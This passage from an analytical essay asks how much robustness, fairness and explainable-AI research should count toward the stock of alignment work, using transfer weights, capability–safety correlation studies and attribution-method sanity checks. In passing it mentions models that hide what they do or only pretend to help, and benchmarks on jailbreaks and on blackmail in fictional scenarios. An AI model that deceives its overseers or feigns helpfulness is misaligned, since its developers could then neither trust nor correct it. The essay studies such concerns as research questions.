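Kasirzadeh replies to a similar objection, that fixes for present systems cannot scale to superintelligent ones. She argues that safety engineering has always been incremental, and that early aircraft inspections grew into today's strict airworthiness rules through decades of learning from failures. She grants that AI poses fundamentally different challenges. That concession weakens the comparison, because early and later inspectors all worked on aircraft, while it is disputed whether an image classifier and an advanced AI agent are as closely related.

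A better reply draws on Hendrycks and Mazeika, who reject the demand that every paper show a direct link to a failure it prevents. Research can also help by exposing dead ends. This fits an effort stock, which measures work done rather than success. Cotton-Barratt's model of a single problem counts fruitless work, so a thousand saliency-map papers that led nowhere could belong in the stock, just as a thousand failed alignment papers would.

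Counting the three fields in full could be justified even if few of their solutions carried over to alignment, but only if alignment researchers would otherwise have had to make the same attempts themselves. This is plausible for adversarial training, which someone worried about reward models would have wanted to try. It is much less plausible for a paper on which statistical standard a lending model should meet, and a full count requires it to be true of the average paper in all three fields.

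## The case for leaving them out

Leaving the three fields out of the stock of alignment research means giving them a weight of zero, which is as strong a claim as counting them in full. Anyone who does this has to believe that alignment researchers would have almost no extra work to do if none of this research existed. They might believe this because they think that the fields study a different problem, that progress in them only brought products to market sooner, that the progress came from bigger models, or that the researchers had other aims.

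### Systems that people can check

When an attacker alters a photograph so that a classifier takes a school bus for an ostrich, anyone who looks at the photograph can see the mistake. An auditor who suspects a lending model of unfairness can compare its decisions with the applicants' records. Alignment researchers worry about cases where such checks fail, because the system hides what it is doing or because its work is too advanced for people to judge. Robustness and fairness researchers usually have an answer key, and alignment researchers may not. (Explainable AI is a partial exception, since nobody can look up why a network gave its answer, and some explanations turned out not to describe the network at all.)

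Christiano has argued for keeping such problems apart when describing his own research at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). One project there concerned anomaly detection, which meant noticing when a model reaches its output by a different internal mechanism from the usual one. People who build self-driving cars also want to detect anomalies. Christiano warned that a reviewer who thought he was trying to prevent car crashes would misjudge the work, because many of his technical decisions would look strange. Trying to satisfy such a reviewer, he said, would push the research in an unhealthy direction. He said that someone who wanted more reliable cars should find out which failures matter most and fix those.

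An interpretability researcher objected that every misaligned model has a bug, meaning that some inputs make it do bad things, so a tool that finds the most insidious bugs should find ordinary ones too. Another participant countered that a tool that checks whether a model is truthfully reporting what it knows would not help with a self-driving car, because the car is not choosing to drive badly. The first researcher answered that the technique behind that tool, which compares a model's internal values on contrasting inputs, could also detect other things. More research on the technique would then help with cars only if it improved the technique in general, rather than just its use for detecting lies.

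That exchange was about whether alignment tools would help with cars. The effort stock depends instead on whether tools built for cars and classifiers help with alignment, and here the case for exclusion is stronger. A method that can catch a model hiding something would probably catch honest mistakes too, but the reverse may not be true.

But Christiano judges particular kinds of work, not whole fields. In the same discussion he said that adversarial evaluation and training could plausibly help with ordinary reliability as well as with future systems. In *AI alignment topics*, an undated funding notice, he asked for projects that advance alignment more than they advance AI in general, and that address existential risk instead of short-term problems. His suggested topics include worst-case guarantees for learning systems. They also include ways to understand a model's internal behaviour,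 provided they would scale to very powerful models and help to prevent exotic failures. These are subjects from robustness and explainable AI with an extra condition attached, and none of his topics concerns fairness. However, he was offering funding for new projects and favoured topics he thought others were neglecting, so the notice is little evidence of how to count existing work.

Alignment research also covers behaviour that people can check. Christiano has pointed out that many people expect much of the harm from AI to come from behaviour that developers would have recognised as bad if they had seen it during training. In those cases developers can tell good behaviour from bad, but they need some assurance that good behaviour in testing will continue after release. Robustness researchers have worked on that problem for years, although mostly with much simpler systems.

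### Progress that brings release forward

The researcher Andrew Critch made a different argument in a 2020 essay on which research areas might help prevent human extinction. One of the areas was robustness to changed conditions, which means keeping a system reliable when the world no longer resembles its training data. Critch expects companies to use progress in this area mostly to release more AI, sooner. He also thinks researchers in the area seldom reflect on society or human values, and so tend not to see the consequences of the technology they help build.

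In the comments, Christiano suggested that Critch was assuming a fixed standard. Under that assumption, a company releases a product once it reaches a certain level of reliability, so better research leads to an earlier release but not a more reliable product. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together and release a product when, for example, its reliability and speed add up to a certain total.

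Suppose a product's reliability and speed both start at 0 and rise by 10 points a year. A company that waits for 50 points of reliability releases the product after five years. If extra research raises the growth in reliability to 15 points a year, the company releases after three years and four months, still with 50 points of reliability. A second company waits until reliability and speed add up to 100 points. Without the extra research, it also releases after five years, with 50 points of each. With the research, it releases after four years, with 60 points of reliability and 40 of speed. The research leads both companies to release sooner, but only the second company's customers get a more reliable product.

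Critch replied that a fixed standard was more or less what he had in mind. He thinks reliability matters so much in decisions about release that treating it as the only factor is roughly right. He added that he did not expect contributions to robustness research to help much in the long run, but that he was not telling people to fear it for speeding things up. Neither he nor Christiano cited evidence about how companies make these decisions. Without such evidence, any guess, including mine, is weak, but a fixed standard seems more likely where a regulator sets a minimum than where companies compete on several features.

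Another commenter did not believe that products that pass a company's internal review and avoid immediate lawsuits would be aligned well enough to avoid catastrophe. This commenter would otherwise have accepted Critch's view.

Even if Critch is right about companies, his argument is a poor reason to exclude robustness research from alignment work, because he applies the same reasoning to alignment. He thinks progress in alignment also hastens the release of powerful systems, which leaves governments less time to agree on treaties. Someone who excludes robustness research on these grounds would have to exclude core alignment work too. And if robustness researchers have solved a problem, it is no longer left for others to solve, whatever companies did with the solution.

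Critch was also writing about changed conditions rather than adversarial examples, which companies have had less reason to defend against. Most image classifiers in real use didn't use adversarial training, and a defence that companies don't use can't help them release products sooner. The argument doesn't extend to the other two fields either, since Critch rates fairness and interpretability research much more highly.

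### Progress that comes from bigger models

A field can also appear to make progress because the models it tests have become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how often this happens. The title is their word for presenting capability gains as safety gains.

Ren and colleagues collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They put the tests on a common scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that captured the most variation between models. They used this sum, which accounted for about 71% of the variation, as each model's capability score. Then they calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety benchmark, which is 100% if the benchmark ranks the models in the same order as capability does and −100% if the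 order is reversed. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and they treated correlations below 40% as low. For image classifiers they measured capability by accuracy on ImageNet, and for calibration by accuracy on the test in question.

| Area | What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Text questions chosen because they fooled earlier models (ANLI) | 81.5% |
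| Robustness | Text with typos, swapped words and other alterations (AdvGLUE) | 65.5% |
| Robustness | Unaltered photographs that are hard to classify (ImageNet-A) | 97.9% |
| Robustness | Pixel changes calculated to fool a classifier (PGD) | −41.8% |
| Robustness | Harmful requests with a calculated suffix (GCG) | −28.4% |
| Bias | Preference for stereotyped sentences (CrowS-Pairs) | 28.5% |
| Bias | Decisions that vary with age, gender or race (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
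| Bias | Stereotyped answers when the text leaves the question open (BBQ) | −37.3% |
| Bias | The same kind of question when the text gives the answer (BBQ) | 76.8% |
| Calibration | Gap between confidence and accuracy (RMS calibration error) | 20.1% |
| Calibration | Brier score | 95.5% |
| Alignment | Quality of answers in conversation (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Alignment | Users' votes between two models (Chatbot Arena) | 62.1% |

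On all of these benchmarks, a higher score means a safer model. The argument for exclusion is strongest for robustness to altered text. The unaltered versions of the AdvGLUE tests had a correlation of 61.7%, so the alterations had barely changed what the benchmark measured. A team could have reported better robustness just by using a larger model.

The argument is weaker for calculated attacks and for most of the bias benchmarks, because scores on these did not rise reliably with capability, and on some of them the more capable models did slightly worse. The negative correlation for pixel attacks should be read with caution, however. It comes from 63 classifiers, most of them trained to resist attacks of various strengths, and some negative correlation was to be expected because stronger training of this kind reduces ordinary accuracy.

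Calibration is a good example of how much depends on the way people keep score. A model is calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. If c is the model's confidence and p is how often it is right at that confidence, the Brier score is the average of

(p − c)² + p(1 − p),

where lower is better. The first term is the calibration error, and the second mostly reflects accuracy. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09. One that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score can still be useful for comparing two calibration methods on the same model, but across models it mostly tracks accuracy.

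For the same reason, the study supports only limited conclusions about past research. Ren and colleagues compared different models, while a typical robustness paper compares the same model with and without a defence. That comparison can show a real improvement even on a benchmark that correlates strongly with capability. Ren and colleagues know this, but they doubt that researchers will keep controlling for capability. They cite research on corrupted images, where early work used measures that did so but later researchers gradually stopped using them.

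A rule that excluded every field with capability-driven benchmarks would also exclude core alignment work, since the two alignment benchmarks in the table correlate more strongly with capabilities than most of the bias benchmarks do. Ren and colleagues accept something close to this conclusion, and call alignment theory a counterproductive guide for safety research. But both alignment benchmarks measure how much people like a model's answers. They are poor measures of alignment in the sense of what a system is trying to do, because a weak model that tries hard to help will do badly on them, and a capable model that is only pretending to help may do well. The study doesn't cover explainable AI because Ren and colleagues found no well-established benchmarks for transparency.

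The sample is also small. With 26 models, chance alone can move a correlation by 20 points or more, so the difference between 33% and 40% means little. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer models released in 2024 and 2025, shows how much sample size can matter. One measure was how often a model correctly recognised a harmless record of an AI agent's actions. Its correlation with general knowledge fell from 85% on the first nine models to 16% on 20 models.

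Their results broadly agree with Ren and colleagues' finding that more capable models are not necessarily safer. Knowledge had a correlation of 60% with success at retail tasks, but −44% with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 8% with resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. When Wang and colleagues roughly doubled the number of models, the last two correlations moved to −16% and 34%, but these estimates were too uncertain to tell whether the relationship had really changed. This is only a partial test of the earlier study, since it used different benchmarks and none of them measured social bias. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, also concludes that capability and safety improve only partly together, and that safety training reduced vulnerability substantially more than greater capability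 alone would predict.

A robustness paper whose gains came from a bigger model can still belong in the effort stock, as other failed attempts do, unless it was only trying to raise ordinary accuracy. Some core alignment papers may have the same problem. Ren and colleagues argue that work by safety teams and well-known safety researchers is labelled safety almost automatically, and that grant applicants have a reason to describe capability research as safety.

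### Work done for other reasons

Many people who worked on robustness wanted products that would not fail. Critch notes that technology companies cannot sell AI systems until those systems can cope with changing conditions, so this kind of robustness has never been especially neglected. One could argue that such work should not count towards alignment, because it would have happened even if nobody had worried about alignment.

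But the stock is not a record of who deserves credit. If a security researcher has shown that a defence fails, an alignment researcher does not need to test it again, whoever paid for the first test. Cotton-Barratt's formulas do not depend on why people did the earlier work.

Sorting papers by motive also gives odd results. In 2002, Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter published a conference paper called *User/Agent Value Alignment*, which Critch describes as the first to introduce the concept of alignment into AI research. As far as he knows, worries about human extinction had nothing to do with it, so a rule that counted only work with that motive would leave it out.

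Critch says that none of the later alignment literature motivated by existential safety cites the same paper, so later researchers may have had to work out its ideas for themselves. Past research saves later researchers effort only if they hear about it, directly or through someone else. The motive behind a piece of research can be a clue to whether alignment researchers heard about it, because people with other aims publish in other places and choose problems that suit those aims. But what alignment researchers actually used is better evidence.

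Motive matters more for choosing what to work on next. Suppose two problems have each received 1,000 researcher-years of work, and a is 100, the value invented earlier. Companies will put another 9,000 researcher-years into the first problem before anyone needs the solution, and nobody else will work on the second. Although the two look equally neglected today, an extra researcher-year on the first will end up as one among 10,000 and add about 0.01 units of benefit, while one on the second will add about 0.1.

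The host of the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* came away thinking that people should ask which safety problems industry will solve in the ordinary course of business. Ren and colleagues similarly suggest that if models get safer in some respect simply by becoming more capable, safety researchers may do better to work on problems that will remain in later models.

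Neither test applies neatly to a whole field. Critch thought that robustness had been somewhat neglected in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, even though companies had strong reasons to fund robustness in general. He credited growing interest in AI safety with part of the improvement since 2015, so some of the robustness work that people might exclude because of its motive was in fact motivated by safety.

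## The case for counting them by degree

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), the essay in which he worried about early release, Critch also scored ten areas of AI research. He rated how much new contributions to each area would help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad, a goal he calls existential safety. He also rated each area's educational value, meaning how much someone with that goal would learn by working in it, and its neglect, meaning how little technical progress it has made compared with what he thinks it needs. A fashionable area can therefore still be neglected. The table gives scores out of 10 for five of these areas.

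| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Accountability research tries to make it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for the effects of AI systems. Preference learning research tries to get a system to learn what people want. Critch calls the scores entirely subjective and says he deferred to almost nobody in choosing them. He formed most of these views during two years of work on *ARCHES*, a report he coauthored on how AI research relates to existential safety.

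Critch's score of 8 for interpretability may not apply to most explainable AI. He distinguishes between explaining a system's answer afterwards, as feature attribution does, and building a system whose reasoning people can follow without extra work. Several of the papers he recommends are about building such systems. He gives three reasons for the high score: developers would misjudge their own systems less often, outsiders could hold developers to account, and rival countries could see enough of each other's systems to make treaties about them. He thinks the treaties may matter most, but only the first reason has much to do with alignment.

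### How solved problems support public demands

Fairness scores well largely because of what Critch calls governance demands, meaning social and political pressure on companies to make their AI systems behave in certain ways. Lawmakers and professional bodies rarely require something that looks technically impossible. If the methods for meeting a demand are ten years of research away, companies can say that nobody could meet it. That is harder to say once researchers have published a working method, and harder still once one company has adopted it. Critch thinks anticipating such demands and preparing solutions is the most important thing a computer scientist can do for existential safety. On this view, a paper on fair lending helps even if nobody worried about extinction reads it, because it makes AI look like a technology governments can regulate.

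Critch also argues that fairness researchers practise turning a disputed social value into something a computer can use, and that they pay more attention to society than most of their colleagues do. He thinks it is unfair to put all of humanity at risk without giving everyone a say, and hopes that concern about fairness will discourage the early release of systems that would concentrate power.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objected in a comment on Critch's essay that many demands on companies are bad. For example, established companies sometimes capture their regulator and get rules that are lenient for them and strict for newcomers. Critch answered that he values fairness research because fairness is a useful demand, whatever the merits of other demands. He said that people fight less when things are fairer, and that he does not much mind that researchers have not yet agreed on the best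 definition of fairness.

This answers Filan's objection in the case of fairness, but it does not show that research makes demands succeed. Critch's example of a company meeting a demand is Twitter's policy on civic integrity, which he describes as a response to pressure from employees and the public. The example shows that companies give way to pressure, but not that a technical result made the pressure effective. Much oversight also needs no new research. Companies that make medical devices containing AI already have to document how they develop and test the devices, and regulators can audit the records and keep a device off the market. A government could require the same of other AI companies now.

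The alignment researcher Rohin Shah used Critch's argument about governance demands to defend robustness research. Most of these demands will describe what people want in ordinary words, such as "fair". To meet one, developers have to work out which behaviour fits the description, train the system to behave that way, and make sure it still does so in conditions unlike its training. Shah expected, for example, that within a decade this approach would prevent language systems from deceiving people into thinking they are human. The third step is robustness to changed conditions, which Critch scored 1 out of 10. That score looks too low if governance demands matter as much as Critch thinks.

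Christiano suspected that most of Critch's unusual views came from unusual estimates of the size of different risks, and said that an argument about those sizes would be the main thing that could change his own mind. Without the estimates, a reader cannot tell how much of the gap between scores of 6 and 1 comes from the research itself and how much from Critch's expectations about the future.

The scores also cannot serve as transfer weights, because they measure help with existential safety rather than alignment. Preference learning is the closest area in the table to alignment, but it scores only 1. If the scores were used as weights, a paper on teaching a system what people want would count a sixth as much as a paper on fair lending. Critch accepts the low score for alignment itself, which he calls "generally unhelpful to existential safety". Alignment usually concerns one system and the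 person or institution it works for, while he worries more about what happens when many institutions use many systems at once. In a later post, *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024), he argued that no technical field, including alignment, is sure to help humanity regardless of how people apply it.

But Critch's scoring avoids a weakness of the two all-or-nothing answers. It allows fields to matter to different degrees, and it keeps a field's usefulness separate from how much work people have already done in it.

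### Jaffe's spillover pool

Economists have a similar problem when they study inventions. A company's inventions depend on its own research and on what it learns from other companies, some of which do much more closely related work than others. In *Technological Opportunity and Spillovers of R&D*, Jaffe (1986) gave each company a "spillover pool", which is the research spending of all other companies, with each company's spending multiplied by its technical closeness to the first.

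Closeness comes from patents. If f is the share of one company's patents in a given technical class and g is the other company's share in the same class, closeness is

Σ fg / √(Σ f² × Σ g²),

where each sum runs over all the classes. The result is 1 if the two companies divide their patents among the classes in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no class in common. Suppose one company has half its patents in computer chips and half in displays, and another has half in displays and half in batteries. Their closeness is 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. If the second company spends $100 million on research, it adds $50 million to the first company's pool.

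Jaffe found that companies got more out of their own research when other companies working on similar technology did more research. Griliches (1992), in *The Search for R&D Spillovers*, reviewed the evidence from this and other methods and concluded that many of the studies were flawed, but that spillovers still seemed common and important. *On the Importance of Geographic and Technological Proximity for R&D Spillovers*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, reports preliminary evidence that spillovers weaken with technical distance, as earlier studies had found, though it says the method is open to criticism.

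The same idea could apply to research fields, using shared references or subject headings instead of patent classes. Such a measure might show that explainable AI is closer to alignment than fairness is. It would not show whether the right weight for explainable AI is 0.3 or 0.003, because a closeness of 0.5 does not mean half of a neighbour's research is useful. Jaffe still had to estimate the effect of the pool from companies' patents, profits and market value, and alignment has no comparable record of results.

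Jaffe's measure also gives the same value in both directions, but research may carry over better in one direction than the other, as with tools for catching a model that hides something. Only the carry-over from the outside field to alignment matters for the alignment stock.

### The effective stock

The effective stock adds outside research to core alignment work after multiplying it by a transfer weight:

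E = C + w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃.

C is the amount of core work, each S is the amount of work in one outside field, and each w is that field's weight, from 0 to 1. One way to interpret the weight is as the amount of core work needed to replace what alignment got from each unit of the field's work. If alignment researchers would have had to write 10 papers to replace what they got from 100 outside papers, the weight is 0.1.

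Suppose there are 3,000 core papers and 30,000 outside papers, round numbers roughly in line with the published counts, and that all the outside papers have the same weight. Under logarithmic returns, the next core paper is worth a/E, compared with a/C on the narrow count, so its value is C/E of the narrow figure.

| Transfer weight | Effective stock | Value of the next core paper, compared with the narrow count |
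|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 3,300 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 33,000 | 9% |

The most important weight is 0.1, the ratio of core papers to outside papers (C/S). At that weight, the outside fields contribute as much to the effective stock as the core work does. Far below it, they add little, so even a tenfold difference in the weight has a small effect. The next core paper is worth 99% of the narrow figure at a weight of 0.001 and 91% at 0.01. A tenfold difference matters much more between 0.03 and 0.3, where the value falls from 77% to 25%. Far above 0.1, the core work is a small part of the total, and halving the weight nearly doubles the value of the next core paper.

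So settling much of the disagreement doesn't require a precise weight, only knowing whether the weight is well below C/S, near it or well above it. The ratio is also uncertain. Toner and Acharya's clusters suggest about 0.05, which was probably too low even in 2021, and the ratio has probably risen since as safety papers have become more common. The argument over what to count becomes less important as the core grows relative to the outside literature. If core papers tripled to 9,000 while outside papers grew to 36,000, a weight of 0.1 would put the next core paper at 71% of the narrow figure instead of 50%.

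The fields can have different weights. Suppose each has 10,000 papers and the weights are 0.2, 0.09 and 0.01, so the effective stock is again 6,000. Leaving out the field with the lowest weight raises the value of the next core paper only from 50% to 51% of the narrow figure, while doubling the highest weight lowers it to 37.5%. Someone with limited time should therefore study the field likely to contribute most, even if another field's weight is more controversial.

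People who are unsure of the weight should average the values that the possible weights imply, rather than the weights themselves. Suppose someone thinks the weight for all 30,000 papers is equally likely to be 0.01 or 1. The average weight is 0.505, which gives an effective stock of 18,150 papers and values the next paper at 17% of the narrow figure. But the next paper is worth 91% of that figure if the weight is 0.01 and 9% if it is 1, for an average of 50%. The 50% is the better estimate because it averages the paper's value in each case. Using the average weight makes new alignment work look about a third as valuable as it should.

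A field's weight is an average over its papers. It can be 0.01 because every paper carries a hundredth of its value over to alignment, or because one paper in a hundred carries over in full and the rest are useless to alignment. The effective stock is the same in both cases. But in the second case, someone who reads 100 papers at random has a 37% chance of finding none of the useful ones, and could easily conclude that the weight is zero. Starting from alignment research and tracing what it used is more reliable.

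### Problems that need separate stocks

The effective stock treats alignment as one problem, so any outside work lowers the value of all new alignment work. In a post in the Pragmatic AI Safety series, Hendrycks and his co-author note that safety problems receive very uneven attention. Machine learning researchers in general know about adversarial robustness, and the AI safety community knows about honesty in AI, but the post describes many areas as extremely neglected, such as getting systems to avoid seeking power and to make moral decisions.

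Suppose alignment consists of two equally important problems, resisting attack and avoiding power-seeking, and each has 1,500 core papers. Another 30,000 papers outside the core count towards resisting attack with a weight of 0.2 and towards avoiding power-seeking with a weight of 0. If everything is counted in a single stock, the total is 3,000 + 6,000 = 9,000 papers, and the next core paper on either problem is worth 33% of the narrow figure, which counts only core papers. If each problem has its own stock, the next paper on resisting attack is worth 1,500/7,500, or 20%, of the narrow figure, and the next paper on avoiding power-seeking is worth 100%. The single stock therefore overstates the value of the next paper on resisting attack and understates the value of the next one on avoiding power-seeking.

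If new researchers can choose a neglected problem, research from outside the field has not reduced the value of their work. A large amount of robustness research is therefore a reason to work on a different alignment problem, but it does not imply that alignment as a whole is crowded. A single total of alignment research is still useful as a rough guide for a funder who is comparing alignment with, say, biological risk and does not know which problems the money would go to.

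Dividing the stock is also difficult because researchers do not agree on a list of alignment problems. Someone who divides the problems finely enough can always find one that nobody has worked on. Separate stocks make sense only where progress on one problem does little for the other.

### Earlier work that makes later work easier

With logarithmic returns, past work can only lower the value of the next unit. But Jaffe found that other companies' research made a company's own research more productive. The effective stock treats outside papers like tasks already completed, but some papers provide tools that make the remaining tasks easier.

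Economists often use a more flexible model of how research produces ideas. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods for estimating such models, call it the Jones law of motion:

(1/A) dA/dt = θA^(−β) I^λ.

A is the level of technology in some area, such as how efficiently chess programs use computing power. The left side is the growth rate of A, as a proportion of its present level. I is the amount of research under way, and θ is a constant. The parameter λ determines how much the growth rate rises when more people work at once. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, but if λ is 0.5, it raises the growth rate by only 41%, perhaps because people duplicate one another's work. The parameter β describes the effect of past progress. Each further percentage gain takes more research than the last if β is positive, and less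 if it is negative.

Suppose λ is 1. Multiplying both sides by A shows that each unit of research adds θA^(1−β) to the level of technology. If β is less than 1, this amount increases as A does, so later researchers achieve more per unit of work than earlier ones did. Once a large stock R has built up, and as long as β is positive, A is roughly proportional to R^(1/β), and the next unit of work adds an amount proportional to R^((1−β)/β). The effect of a stock ten times larger then depends on β:

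- If β is 2, the next unit adds about 3.2 times less, as with the square-root returns mentioned earlier.
- If β is 1, it adds the same amount.
- If β is 0.5, it adds ten times more.

As β becomes very large, the result of this formula approaches the tenfold fall under logarithmic returns. By this measure, the simple logarithm is the most pessimistic case.

That comparison assumes that benefit is proportional to A. If it is proportional to log A instead, the same law gives logarithmic returns, because log A rises in proportion to log R. Erdil and colleagues point out that for some measures of progress, it is unclear whether to use the measure itself, its logarithm or its exponential. Without an agreed measure for alignment, it is hard to say even in principle whether returns to alignment research are rising or falling.

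Under Jones's law, progress also depends on the timing of research, which a stock of papers doesn't measure. If λ is 0.5 and A changes little, 1,000 people working for one year make about a third as much progress as 100 people working for ten years, although both groups put in 1,000 researcher-years. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of earlier estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns to doing more research at the same time. This may apply to core alignment work, because much of it is so recent that many researchers must have been trying similar things at once.

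One could allow for tools in the effective stock by letting the outside fields raise a as well as E. In the example with 3,000 core papers and 30,000 outside papers, a weight of 0.1 halves the value of the next core paper. If tools from the outside fields also double what each core paper achieves, the effects cancel and the next core paper is worth as much as it is on the narrow count. So someone can believe that these fields have contributed a great deal to alignment without believing that they have made further work less valuable.

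Erdil and colleagues say that one would ideally decide which research to include by choosing the measure that makes the law best fit the record of progress. For chess programs, a narrow measure would count the people who work on the leading programs, and a broad one would count everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a new field, the narrow measure can grow much faster because it starts from a lower base. But often neither measure predicts progress noticeably better than assuming that research has no effect.

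They also quote economists who wanted to study the falling price of light but gave up because too many kinds of research had contributed to it. These included work on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and the economists did not know how to build a series that covered them all. The price of light at least has a long historical record. Anyone who tried to find transfer weights for alignment by fitting a curve would have the same trouble measuring the research, and would also have no record of progress to compare it with.

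### How work passes from one field to another

The alternative is to look for particular things that alignment researchers took from the other fields. They can take several kinds of thing:

- Methods: a technique for one kind of model may work on another, perhaps after some changes.
- Tests: a benchmark, or a rule about how to evaluate a claim, can show whether a new method works.
- Negative results: evidence that an approach fails can save other people from trying it.
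- Test cases: a simple problem with a known answer lets researchers check a more general tool. If they know that a hiring model relies on gender, they can see whether their tool detects it.
- People: someone who trained in one field can move to another and bring their skills along.
- Institutions: conferences, peer review rules, professional standards and laws can outlast the problems that led people to create them.

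Suppose alignment researchers took 20 useful results from a literature of 10,000 papers, and would have needed 15 papers of their own to replace each one. The literature saved them 300 papers, so its weight is 300/10,000, or 0.03. The 15 is the hardest number to estimate. Citation counts can make it look too high, because hundreds of alignment papers may cite a method that one person could have reinvented in a week. They can also understate the value of negative results, because people rarely cite a paper to explain why they did not try something.

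These kinds of transfer also affect the model differently. A negative result, or a method that solves a problem outright, leaves less for alignment researchers to do, so it belongs in the effective stock. Tests and test cases mostly make later work more productive, an effect that a simple logarithm leaves out. Researchers who change fields are easy to count twice. If a robustness researcher moves into alignment and publishes there, the core count already includes them, so the weight for robustness should include only the value of their earlier training.

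Effects on institutions are the hardest to count this way. A law that requires companies to test their systems may lead them to use alignment methods sooner or more carefully, but it does not reduce the research needed to develop those methods. Critch's argument about governance demands mostly concerns such effects. He could be right to give fairness research 6 out of 10 for existential safety even if its transfer weight for alignment is close to zero.

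## Whether explanation methods describe the models they explain

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what the model computed. In the earlier example of a bank that turns down a loan application, an explanation that attributes the refusal to two missed payments is faithful if those payments lowered the model's score, and unfaithful if the model relied on the applicant's postcode instead. Much of what explainable AI could offer alignment depends on faithfulness, because someone who worries that a model is pursuing the wrong goal learns nothing from an explanation that would look the same whatever the model was doing.

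### How the methods compute their scores

The simplest feature attribution is the gradient. An image classifier turns an image into a score for each possible label, and the gradient measures how fast one of those scores changes when a pixel changes slightly. Drawing the gradient for every pixel gives a saliency map.

The gradient only describes very small changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a function of one variable,

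f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. If x is an applicant's income in some unit, income above 1 adds nothing to their credit score. At x = 2 the function is flat, so the gradient is 0 and income seems irrelevant. But the same applicant with no income would have scored 0 instead of 1.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed a method called integrated gradients, which compares the input with a baseline, a neutral input such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline b to the input x and adds up the gradient on the way. The score of feature i is

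(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. This equals f(2) − f(0). The scores from integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness.

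The scores depend on the choice of baseline. With a black baseline, xᵢ − bᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so a penguin's black back gets a score of 0 even if it is the reason the model classifies the image as a penguin.

LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017) need no access to the inside of a model. They make many altered copies of the input, record the model's output for each, and fit a simple linear model whose coefficients serve as the scores. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write both methods as a search for the linear model g that minimises

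Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² π(x′) + Ω(g),

where x′ runs over the altered copies, π sets how much each copy counts, and Ω penalises complicated explanations. LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original and prefers explanations with few features. SHAP chooses π and Ω so that the scores approximate Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a payoff among players. To find a feature's Shapley value, one switches the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, notes how much the output changes when that feature's turn comes, and averages over every possible order.

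SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete, but they can disagree. Suppose a model outputs the lower of two ratings, an applicant has ratings of 1 and 3, and the baseline is 0 for both. Integrated gradients scores the first rating 1 and the second 0, because the first is the lower of the two all along the path from the baseline. The Shapley method changes the ratings from 0 to their actual values one at a time and averages the results over both orders. In either order, the output rises only when the last rating is changed, so each rating scores 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

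"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" chose its explanation method by listing properties the method should have, because the researchers could not think of a good experiment. When an explanation looked wrong, they could not tell whether the fault lay with the method, the model or the altered inputs used in the test. Later researchers tried to design experiments that could separate these three causes.

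### Randomising the model

If a saliency map describes what a network has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built two tests on this idea. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers in stages, from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of those labels. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained one.

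The plain gradient passed both tests. So did Grad-CAM, which scores coarse regions of an image using one of the network's last layers. However, on one measure of image similarity, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 changed as little as those of the methods that failed. Guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed most clearly. Its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. They are sharp and attractive, and they look much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that uses no trained model.

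With integrated gradients, the positive and negative scores lost almost all resemblance to the originals as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the outline of a bird stayed visible in the maps through several more steps. With a black baseline, the method multiplies each pixel's brightness by a number that depends on the model. Even if that number is noise, the picture stays visible, and a person looking at the map could easily think the network had recognised the bird.

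Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the result of the first test depends partly on the task. In a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image contains only a digit. A network with random weights may respond most strongly to the digit, and the correct map for a trained network also highlights the digit, so the two networks' maps can match even if the method is working properly.

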